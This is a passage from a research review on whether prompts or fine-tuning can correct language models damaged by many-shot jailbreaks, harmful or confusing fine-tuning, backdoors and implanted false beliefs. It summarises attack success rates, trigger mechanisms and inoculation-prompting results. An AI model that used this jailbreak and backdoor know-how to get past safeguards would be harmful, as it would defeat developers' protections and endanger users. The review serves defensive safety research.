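| Corrective text | Where it stood | Model | Harmful demonstrations | Attack success rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals | first | Vicuna | 10 | 87% to 56% | 1.7 |
| 20 refusals | first | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% to 54% | 0.3 |
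| 2 warnings | first and last | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% to 2% | 4.3 |
| 4 matched refusals with instructions | first | average of three | 50 | 45% to 7% | 2.3 |
| 10 refusals | first | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% to 55.0% | 0.4 |
| 1 refusal | first | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% to 58.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 refusal | middle | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% to 42.5% | 0.9 |
| 1 refusal | last | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% to 4.2% | 3.7 |

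(In two rows, "first" is an inference. Chen, Wei and colleagues put their examples ahead of the user's query, which presumably held the harmful demonstrations, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't specify where their ten refusals went. The method they copied puts them first.)

Placement is the only factor anyone has isolated. The last three rows use the same refusal, model and attack, and moving the refusal from the start to the end makes its effect about 16 times as large.

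The number of refusals seems to matter much less, at least when they come first. Ten refusals moved Llama only slightly further than one did, although the two defences used different examples. In the tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, two matched refusals lowered the average rate from 55.9% to 18.5%, and four lowered it to 16.2%. Nobody has tried hundreds of refusals against hundreds of harmful demonstrations, which would test whether each refusal is as strong as each harmful demonstration.

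The effect of wording is the hardest to judge. The two warnings had about 15 times as much effect on Claude 2.0 as 20 refusals did, but one of the warnings was also in a better position. When a written reminder and fixed refusals were each tested against the same 50 harmful demonstrations, both results were about 20%. A fair test would compare a warning and a refusal in the same final position on the same model. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to think that a warning is inherently stronger than an example.

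Adding demonstrations to a safety prompt doesn't always help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, using six attacks on models including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. When the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe AI assistant, adding demonstrations raised the share of safe answers by 2.0% on average. When the system prompt gave it the task of producing safe responses, adding them lowered that share by 6.6% on average, and by as much as 21.2%.

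They suggest that demonstrations reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. Their formula for the second effect gives an instruction roughly L₀/(L₀ + L_F) of the attention, where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F the length of the demonstrations. A 50-token instruction followed by 450 tokens of demonstrations would get about a tenth of the attention. But the same formula applies to a role prompt of the same length, so the loss of attention alone can't explain why demonstrations affect the two prompts in opposite ways. It is therefore safer for a developer to test a warning and a set of refusals together before using both.

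A system prompt sits in the position these experiments found weakest. The company with the bank-fraud problem could still add text after each request, because its own software assembles the prompt, but that text might then count as part of the user's message and lose the authority of the system role. None of these experiments measured that trade-off.

### Does the gradient account explain SafeEnd?

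Chen, Zhang and colleagues present SafeEnd as following from theory. They argue that harmful demonstrations act like harmful fine-tuning and that the appended refusal acts like a gradient step in the opposite direction.

They first gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded each model's internal state at the last token. They projected these states onto two dimensions chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After one demonstration, the states lay among those of harmful requests. They moved closer to those of harmless requests with each increase in demonstrations, and after 16 they lay among them.

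The drift is good evidence that the demonstrations change how the model represents the request. It doesn't show that gradient descent causes the change, since any process that makes a model more likely to comply might move its state the same way. A direct test, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't run, would fine-tune the model on the same demonstrations and compare the direction of the resulting change with the direction of the drift.

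Their argument for the gradient account is mathematical, and its central step is a definition:

Z*(x) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ ∇Lᵢ)

Z(x; θ) is the model's internal state for request x with weights θ, and Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th of N harmful demonstrations. Z* is the state after the model has read all N of them. The symbol := means "is defined as", so the equation makes the effect of reading the demonstrations equal to that of a gradient step on them by definition, when the derivation was supposed to prove this. The rest is a standard approximation showing that a small gradient step changes the state in proportion to the gradient.

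An earlier step uses the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, but that theorem holds for any text, so it can't fill the gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the account as an approximation in their list of limitations.

The definition also divides by N, the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration's gradient would by itself move the state by one unit, sixteen demonstrations would move it by 16 ÷ 16, or one unit, the same as a single demonstration. So the formula doesn't predict that the attack gets stronger with more demonstrations, which is the observation it is meant to explain. The paper's formula for actual harmful fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing, so the two supposedly equivalent processes grow differently with N.

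Dropping the division or letting the step size η grow with N could fix this, but the growth would then be an assumption of the theory. Averaging over more demonstrations could still strengthen an attack a little by cancelling out their individual quirks, but that effect would soon level off.

The effect of real attacks doesn't always grow with the number of examples either. Xhonneux and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (2024) that demonstrations made Llama models more likely to give harmful answers, but the probability levelled off and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples. Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless questions and filler text can weaken refusal is also hard to reconcile with a theory in which harmful gradients cause the damage.

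The theory's account of the correction has a separate problem. It adds two shifts in the state at the request x, one from the harmful demonstrations and one from the refusal:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

SafeEnd puts the refusal after the request x. In GPT-style models, later tokens can't affect the internal state at earlier ones, a restriction that Wang, Yang and colleagues rely on in their own analysis of position. The refusal therefore can't change the model's state at the request. It can change only later states, including the one from which the model starts its answer. The equation would make sense for that later state, but the drift measurements cover only prompts that end with the request.

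The same refusal brought all four models to between 3.5% and 4.5%, although they had started anywhere from 10% to 63.5%. It moved Llama by 3.7 in log-odds, Qwen by 2.9, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 0.9 to 1.0. Simple addition also fits these results poorly, because a fixed opposing push would have left the models about as far apart as before. The appended text seems to set the model's behaviour afresh, regardless of the earlier harmful demonstrations.

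Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose that one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful answers because safety training gives refusals an unusually large gradient. This can't explain the effect of placement by itself, because the same refusal had a much larger effect at the end than at the start. The step-by-step version of gradient descent correctly predicts the order of the three positions but underestimates the size of the effect, since a single corrective step in the one-weight example moves the weight only a tenth of the way back.

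### Is the model still answering the request?

A demonstration normally comes before the request, as an example to follow. SafeEnd puts it after the request, so the prompt ends with an already answered question about security checks instead of the user's question. The model might then comment on that exchange, repeat the refusal, or say something harmless about security guidelines. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count all of these as successful defences, even if the model was no longer responding to the user's request.

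One set of results supports this worry. SafeEnd cut the success rates of Crescendo and X-teaming, another attack spread over several turns, to 0.0% in all four models and on both sets of requests. Without a defence, those 16 rates ranged from 36% to 100%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that the method carries over to new attacks. But a correction that opposes the harmful context would more typically leave a few successes, as happened with many-shot prompts, whereas a change of subject could remove them all.

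The extra exchange does not always stop the model from answering the user's earlier request. Llama solved 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it, and its refusals of harmless questions barely rose. But those tests contained no harmful demonstrations. After a harmful request, a refusal looks like a suitable reply, so the model may treat the request as already dealt with.

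Three changes to the prompt would help to settle the matter. The table shows what each should do under the two explanations.

| Change to the prompt | If the refusal corrects the model | If the extra exchange displaces the request |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the refusal with a harmless exchange of the same length | attack success stays high | attack success still falls |
| Move the refusal to just before the request | attack success stays low | attack success rises again |
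| Keep the harmful demonstrations and the refusal, but make the request harmless | the model answers the request | the model often ignores it or refuses |

The second change is the most revealing, because it keeps the refusal near the end of the prompt and leaves the user's request last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried placing the refusal at the beginning, in the middle of the harmful demonstrations and after the request, but not in this position. It would also help if the judge recorded whether each response complied with the request, refused it or was off topic.

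The format of the experiment could matter as well. All the questions in the many-shot prompts began with "How can I", and so does the question in SafeEnd's refusal. The refusal therefore closely fits the pattern of the harmful demonstrations except for its answer, which may give it more influence than a refusal in another style. The success against Crescendo and X-teaming suggests that the match isn't essential, if the model was still answering the request in those tests.

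If a corrective prompt makes the company's assistant change the subject instead of writing a fake bank message, it prevents the fraud even if it hasn't restored the assistant's normal behaviour. The difference matters when a harmless request follows a harmful context. For instance, a worried customer might paste in a long series of scam messages and ask which signs to look for. The assistant could answer if the correction had restored its normal behaviour.

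## Can a prompt correct a model that fine-tuning has changed?

A prompt can often correct a fine-tuned model, at least for requests like the examples in the prompt. In one experiment, 32 or fewer good examples almost cancelled the harm that fine-tuning had done. In another, a single example refusal cut the attack success rate from 11% to below 1%. Prompts worked much less well against false beliefs that a model had learned from thousands of documents.

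A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so an experiment can only show whether the behaviour stays absent while the prompt is in place, even when a request contains what normally triggers it.

### Good training data with bad effects

To test context confusion, Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 answers that were appropriate in their own setting, then asked 1,000 questions from a related setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. After training models to select breeding animals by sex, they asked about the equal treatment of men and women. After training models to preserve research data, they asked about the privacy of people who use apps and devices. A third set of training answers described fights and dangerous leaps, and its test questions were about keeping people safe.

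One question was whether a smart-home service should get consent before it keeps background noise from recordings. Llama 3 8B's original answer was to get explicit consent. After fine-tuning, its answer was to keep the raw recordings, because background noise can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use.

Another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and answers that scored 70 or more counted as misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

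| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% to 34.4% | 1.0% to 11.9% | 6.9% to 18.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 15.3% | 6.3% to 17.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% to 43.6% | 2.4% to 31.2% | 25.8% to 31.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% to 51.1% | 2.2% to 28.2% | 20.9% to 27.2% |

On gender equality, the log-odds moved by between 3.2 and 4.5, compared with about 6.5 for Claude 2.0 after 205 harmful demonstrations. Misaligned answers became the majority in only one of the twelve cases. So a corrective prompt usually had to counter a weakened prior rather than a reversed one, like the 95% prior in the earlier worked example.

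The damage was also narrow. No fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions more than 2% of the time, so a developer who ran only those questions would have found nothing to correct.

Bakman and colleagues wrote this training data for the experiment, but they found a similar effect with Dolly, a public dataset for instruction tuning. They selected 391 questions that require a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers to questions about fairness between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions.

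### Examples worked and a general instruction didn't

Bakman and colleagues tried two corrective prompts. One was a general instruction that appropriate behaviour depends on context and that the model should distinguish between situations that sound alike. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned responses on privacy by 11 to 29 percentage points, and this prompt lowered it by at most 6. On the other two subjects, the prompt sometimes made misalignment worse, mainly in the Llama models.

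The other prompt contained between 2 and 32 good answers from the affected domain, with a different set for each question. These demonstrations nearly eliminated the damage in all three domains, except for Llama 3 8B on gender equality. That was the only case in which most answers had become misaligned. But Llama 3.2 3B had a misalignment rate of 43.6% on the same questions, only about 0.3 lower in log-odds, and the demonstrations did correct it. Llama 3 8B's higher starting rate is therefore unlikely to fully explain the exception.

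They then tried putting the good answers into the training data instead. They added between 10 and 250 examples from the affected domain to the original 1,000 and fine-tuned the models on the mixture.

| Domain | Good answers in the prompt | Good answers in training needed to reach the original rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 2 to 32 nearly eliminated the damage, except in Llama 3 8B | 25 |
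| Privacy | 2 to 32 nearly eliminated it | 50 |
| Physical safety | 2 to 32 nearly eliminated it | 50 for the Qwen models, 10 for the Llama models |

On privacy, prompting came close to the original rate with fewer examples than training needed. The comparison isn't quite fair to training, because its added examples were mixed with 1,000 others that pushed the model the other way, while the prompt contained no opposing examples. It also measures prevention rather than repair, since the good answers were added during the harmful fine-tuning. Repair may take far fewer examples. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), further training on a single refusal restored safety in models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

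The good examples had to come from the right domain, whether they were put in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. Mixing up to 4,000 general safety examples into the training data, four times the number of original examples, did not reliably reduce the damage. This is a serious practical limit because a developer has to find the affected domain before writing demonstrations for it. For the assistant that picked up its habit from a bank's marketing texts, general examples of refusing fraud might not help much. Examples of declining to write as a bank probably would, but the company would first have to notice the problem.

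Measurements inside the models suggest why the domain matters. Bakman and colleagues recorded each model's internal state at the last token of a question. Before fine-tuning, the states for the training questions and for questions in the affected domain were already very similar, and fine-tuning moved both in much the same direction. When they added the average of this movement to the original model's states, that model also began to give misaligned answers. When they made the two kinds of question less alike during fine-tuning, it did less damage in most settings.

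Good demonstrations may work by undoing this confusion, so that the model no longer processes a question about household recordings as if it were about a wildlife survey. This is a guess, because Bakman and colleagues did not measure how the demonstrations change the model's internal state. They also did not try demonstrations on unrelated subjects, so the effect might come from any long prompt. The fine-tuning used bare questions and answers, and a long prompt makes the input look less like that data, which might weaken what the model learned from it. The failure of the general instruction is only weak evidence against this explanation, because three sentences change the input much less than 32 exchanges do.

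### Safety prompts after harmless fine-tuning

The form of the prompt does matter after another kind of accidental damage. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics data that contained nothing harmful. The attack success rate on 400 harmful requests still rose from 2.75% to 11.00%.

They then tried three kinds of corrective text: the safety prompt that Meta recommends for the model, a reminder placed before and after the request, and a single example refusal of the kind that Wei and colleagues used against jailbreaks. In some runs they added the text only after training, while in others they also added the same text to every mathematics question during training.

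| Corrective text | Used only after training | Used during and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety prompt | 1.08% | 18.08% |
| Reminder before and after the request | 0.17% | 21.50% |
| One example refusal | 0.42% | 27.58% |

When the model had not seen the text during fine-tuning, all three brought the rate below the original 2.75%. The single refusal moved the log-odds by about 3.4. In the SafeEnd experiments, one refusal at the start of a prompt full of harmful demonstrations moved Llama 3.1's log-odds by only 0.2. The models and requests differ, but the log-odds formula predicts a difference in this direction.

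The correction undid part of the model's improvement in mathematics. Fine-tuning had raised its score from 20.3% to 33.4%, but the score fell to 28.9% with the example refusal and 31.3% with the reminder.

The right-hand column is much more worrying. A model fine-tuned with Meta's safety prompt complied with 18.08% of the harmful requests when the prompt was present and 6.83% when it was absent. The model had learned to answer every question that came with the safety prompt, so the prompt now made compliance more likely. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. Training with the same system prompt that the product will use is a natural choice, but it may weaken the prompt's ability to correct the model later.

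Fine-tuning made the safety prompt less effective on GPT-3.5, but it did not make the model comply more often without the prompt. With the prompt, the model complied with 0.75% of the requests before fine-tuning and 4.50% after. Without it, the rate fell from 27.25% to 22.75%.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the safety prompt with safety training. Adding 2,483 refusals to the mathematics data cut Llama's rate on the 400 requests from 11.00% to 0.25%, slightly better than the prompt managed. But the refusals were similar in style to those requests. To test reach, the researchers wrote 100 requests that began like a mathematics problem and ended with a harmful demand. The original model complied with 4% of these and the fine-tuned one with 22%. The added refusals lowered that only to 14%, while the safety prompt lowered it to 5%. So here the prompt reached further than the extra training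 data. (The result comes from one training run, and all 100 requests ended with a version of the same demand, so it is a narrow test of reach.)

The safety prompt almost completely suppressed the damage for plain requests, but a determined user could still bring much of it back. When the researchers used the safety prompt and added an optimised string of characters to each request, the fine-tuned model complied 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model.

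### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) applied common remedies to models that had learned from bad examples. The models then seemed fixed on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. The safety prompt that made Llama less safe is a mild case of the same problem.

In one experiment, GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to write its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The instruction is harmless and the questions had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembles the insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to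 a question about making money quickly, but gave them 4.3% of the time when "in the maritime industry" was added to the question.

Later training on good data helped much more, but it didn't fully correct the model. After fine-tuning first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction.

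The third remedy they tested, inoculation prompting, is the most relevant to correction by prompt because it uses a prompt during training. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the bad training examples, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

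The method works well on ordinary prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the same sentence about a malicious assistant prevented nearly all emergent misalignment from three datasets. But they found that some system prompts could still trigger misaligned answers, and Dubiński and colleagues found that these include prompts a developer might write to make a model behave better. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the malicious instruction gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told them to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

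An instruction that forbids a trained behavior can also bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each in a distinctive format. When a question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of these, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. The inoculation prompt brought it back nearly 100% of the time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back at a substantial rate.

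Results varied widely between training runs, and when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very similar wordings brought the persona back, so the finding isn't a general rule about corrective instructions. It does show that a developer can't assume an instruction against a behaviour will reduce it, because an instruction that shares enough with the training context may increase the behaviour instead.

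Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. The first was training the model on answers it had written itself. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Opposite and harmless prompts no longer had any effect. The second change was including the reasoning behind each answer, which lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%.

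Which prompts bring the behaviour back is hard to tell from their wording. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad advice with the malicious instruction and then tried many system prompts. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious instruction. (That instruction asks for malice outright, so it is a less surprising trigger than the harmless ones.)

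For each prompt, Kwon and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal state just before answering resembled its average state on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. When a separate text model judged how similar the two prompts were in meaning, the correlations between that similarity and misalignment were 0.67 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which somewhat inflates the results for the internal measure, and they stress that a correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

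Still, their result agrees with the one from context confusion. In both, the behaviour appeared when the model's internal state was close to the state in which it had learned the behaviour. If that is the mechanism, a corrective prompt works by moving the model away from that state, and a prompt that sounds sensible can still fail by moving the model towards it. A developer who has the weights could check which way a prompt moves the model before relying on it. A developer without the weights would have to test the prompt on inputs that resemble the bad training data, which requires knowing what that data was.

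### Demonstrations against backdoors

A backdoor is misbehaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. To create one, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and pairs it with a wrong answer. Backdoors are a demanding test of a corrective prompt because the experimenter can put the trigger in every request and check whether the prompt still corrects the model.

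Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, put four kinds of trigger into Llama 2 7B by tampering with 10% of its training data. They then added five correctly labelled examples of each class to the prompt, giving ten for film reviews (positive or negative) and 30 for questions (six types). Here the attack success rate is the share of inputs with a trigger that receive the attacker's label. The table shows this rate without a defence and with examples that also explained why each label was right.

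| Trigger | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99% to 10% | 99% to 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% to 53% | 100% to 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69% to 28% | 52% to 0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% to 40% | 100% to 0.2% |

The largest correction in this section was for the rare word in film reviews. Ten examples moved the log-odds by about 6.9, which overturned a default that fine-tuning had made almost certain.

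Prompting worked far less well against the other triggers in film reviews, where between 28% and 53% of attacks still succeeded, perhaps partly because those prompts contained a third as many examples as the prompts for question types. Explanations helped in nearly every case, but choosing examples similar to the input was often no better than choosing them at random. The prompts also lowered accuracy on clean questions from about 97% to about 89%, though they hardly changed accuracy on clean film reviews.

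Instructions also helped somewhat. When Mo and colleagues asked a newer model, Llama 3 8B, to check whether its first answer was correct, the success rates of the same four triggers on film reviews fell from 95–100% to 23–38%. Unlike the general instruction in the privacy experiment, this request made the model look again at a particular answer.

The demonstrations suppressed these backdoors even when the trigger was present, so they did more than hide the backdoors from a test. But they didn't disable the backdoors, because the weights were unchanged and the attack worked as before without the demonstrations. Sorting reviews is also easier to correct than a model's general conduct, because there are only two possible answers and the developer knows which task the user will bring. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations are hard to choose for open-ended requests, although they had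 some success on film reviews with demonstrations from a pool of 28 other tasks.

### False beliefs that resist correction

Prompts did worst against beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false statement as true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They did this for 24 false statements and then put the model under several kinds of pressure:

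- An instruction told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its belief only slightly.
- When asked to find the error in a text that contained the false statement, the model typically failed, except with the least plausible statements.
- A second model argued against the belief over four turns. The trained model mostly kept its belief, and often tried to convert its opponent.
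- Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in a separate test on Qwen3 32B, with up to 1,200 tokens of thought.

The debate is the strongest evidence of the four because the opponent attacked the false statement directly, while the instruction didn't name it. None of the four was a set of demonstrations, so they don't show whether a few dozen correct answers about baking would have worked better.

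Beliefs that contradict basic science were easier to correct with a prompt. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text. The correct knowledge was evidently still in the weights, and the right prompt could elicit it. The same may be true of the models that prompts corrected well, since a model that sorts reviews correctly until it sees a trigger clearly still has the right behaviour. Training also used far more data for each belief (40,000 documents) than for context confusion (1,000 examples). That fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that light fine-tuning mostly shifts a model's prior, while heavier fine-tuning changes more.

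Slocum and colleagues also used prompts to give the same false beliefs to a model that had not been fine-tuned on them. For each belief, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best one. The prompted model used the belief in related tasks about as readily as a fine-tuned model did, but it often gave the belief up in a debate. A corrective prompt for a damaged model also contradicts what the weights contain, so the model might give up the correction in the same way.

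Training a model to trust its prompt narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. On simple questions, the fine-tuned model used the new fact as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, in 86% of answers, up from 9% for the original model.

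The belief from the prompt was still weaker than one trained directly into the model. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model whether it was sure and then say that authoritative sources disagreed. Models that had learned the fact from documents kept asserting it more often than models that had it only from the prompt, and the gap remained after further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt.

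This suggests that if a company relies on a corrective prompt, its assistant might decline to write a bank's message at first but give in when the user objects twice. The risk may be smaller than these experiments imply, because they used false facts that contradicted everything else the model had learned. The model's earlier safety training supports a prompt that restores good conduct, to the extent that fine-tuning has left that training intact.

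## What does correction by fine-tuning achieve, and how long does each kind of correction last?

Fine-tuning puts a correction in the model's weights, where it applies to every conversation and no user can delete it. The correction can still fail in a long harmful context. In one set of experiments, longer many-shot jailbreaking attacks still worked on models trained to resist them. In another, a trained model resisted attacks of nearly every length the researchers could test. Corrections in a prompt tend to weaken as the conversation gets longer, but a developer can train a model to keep much of a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed.

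### Training against many-shot jailbreaking

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the starting level C in the power law C·n^(−α) + K but didn't lower the exponent α.

They then trained on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations with harmless answers, then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they used an early version of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model, and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. When the attack worked, the harmful answer received a low reward. Both methods raised C again but barely changed α or K.

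If K is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the negative log-probability down to some level ℓ is

n = (C/ℓ)^(1/α)

At α = 0.5, the number of demonstrations an attack needs grows with the square of C, so raising C may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But the longest windows grew about 2,500-fold during 2023, and training would have had to raise C fifty-fold to keep pace at this α. An attacker can also lower C by combining the demonstrations with another kind of jailbreak. Anil and colleagues found that this made harmful answers more likely at every length they tried. Halving C would cut the number of demonstrations needed to a quarter. To stop the attack at any length, training would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

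With enough supervised training on the attack, demonstrations of harmless behaviour also stopped making a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave one a high probability. Harmful demonstrations had as much effect as before. The one-weight example of gradient descent has the same imbalance.

### Fine-tuning with input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result by combining fine-tuning with input cleaning in the software around the model. Many-shot prompts work better when the fake answers carry the marker that the chat format uses for the assistant's own replies. Input cleaning strips these markers from user messages, so an attacker has to make up labels instead.

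The fine-tuning set for Llama 3.1 8B had about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 harmful demonstrations, and each attack was followed by a proper answer to its last request. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used made-up labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from a prompt.

The table shows how often the model answered inappropriately, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given the longest prompts tested. These prompts had 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of requests.

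| Test | Neither | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults, same source as training | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because a small model can't follow a conversation with unfamiliar labels. A larger model might follow it easily, which would make fine-tuning matter more.

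Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that training changed the slope, which measures how quickly harmful answers become more likely as demonstrations are added. A negative slope means that adding demonstrations still strengthens the attack.

| Test | Slope with cleaning only | Slope with cleaning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 |
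| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | +0.005 |

On three of the four tests, more demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. On the fourth, training reduced the slope by about 40%, but Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would still start to succeed at around 256 demonstrations. That many demonstrations would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what they give as the model's context window.

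Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the made-up labels in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as the ones they tested. Their flat slopes show that a model can learn to ignore harmful demonstrations at lengths it was trained on. It is not known whether it would also ignore several hundred, though training on longer attacks might extend the protection.

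The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did equally well on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. This is some evidence that removing the weakness does not damage in-context learning in general. The main drawback was in style. In long, harmless conversations, the judge preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

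### Which correction reaches further?

A model can learn different things from the same examples depending on whether it is prompted with them or fine-tuned on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then tested it on conclusions that followed from them.

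In one dataset, sentences about fictional celebrities put the name before the description. In the test, the model saw a description and had to pick the matching name from four options. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training.

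The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. For another test, Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense words. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. Prompting still did better on reversals and simple logical deductions, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Prompting had almost no advantage on categories that the documents barely mentioned.

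Fine-tuning caught up with prompting, and often did better, once the researchers added inferences from the facts to the training data. They generated these inferences by having a model read the facts in its prompt and write down what followed from them. If conduct works like factual knowledge, a company that trains its assistant to refuse fake bank messages should also train it on examples that apply the rule to forged invoices and lottery emails.

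Ghosh and colleagues found no such advantage for prompting. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, strings of symbols from invented languages with strict grammars. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a random correct string than to one with a single error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Fine-tuning also did better than prompting in most models when given the same number of strings. But on languages with one to five changed grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked well only on the language closest to the original.

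The same group also compared the methods on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that fine-tuning generalized better to new material. They trust that result less because the models may have seen the data during their original training.

Mishra and colleagues got equally mixed results with Qwen3 4B. They tested six combinations in which the four training examples and the test questions came from different datasets. Prompting was more accurate in three and fine-tuning in the other three. For instance, when the examples were film reviews, fine-tuning was better at judging the tone of financial news (68% against 42%) and prompting was better with poems (65% against 57%).

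Neither method, therefore, generally carries over better to new cases. Prompting seems to have its clearest advantage when the new case requires the model to reason from what it has read, as with the celebrities. None of these experiments measured conduct, for which there is less evidence. In the closest result, Lyu and colleagues found that a safety prompt protected better against disguised harmful requests than extra refusals in the training data did.

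### When alignment training carries over

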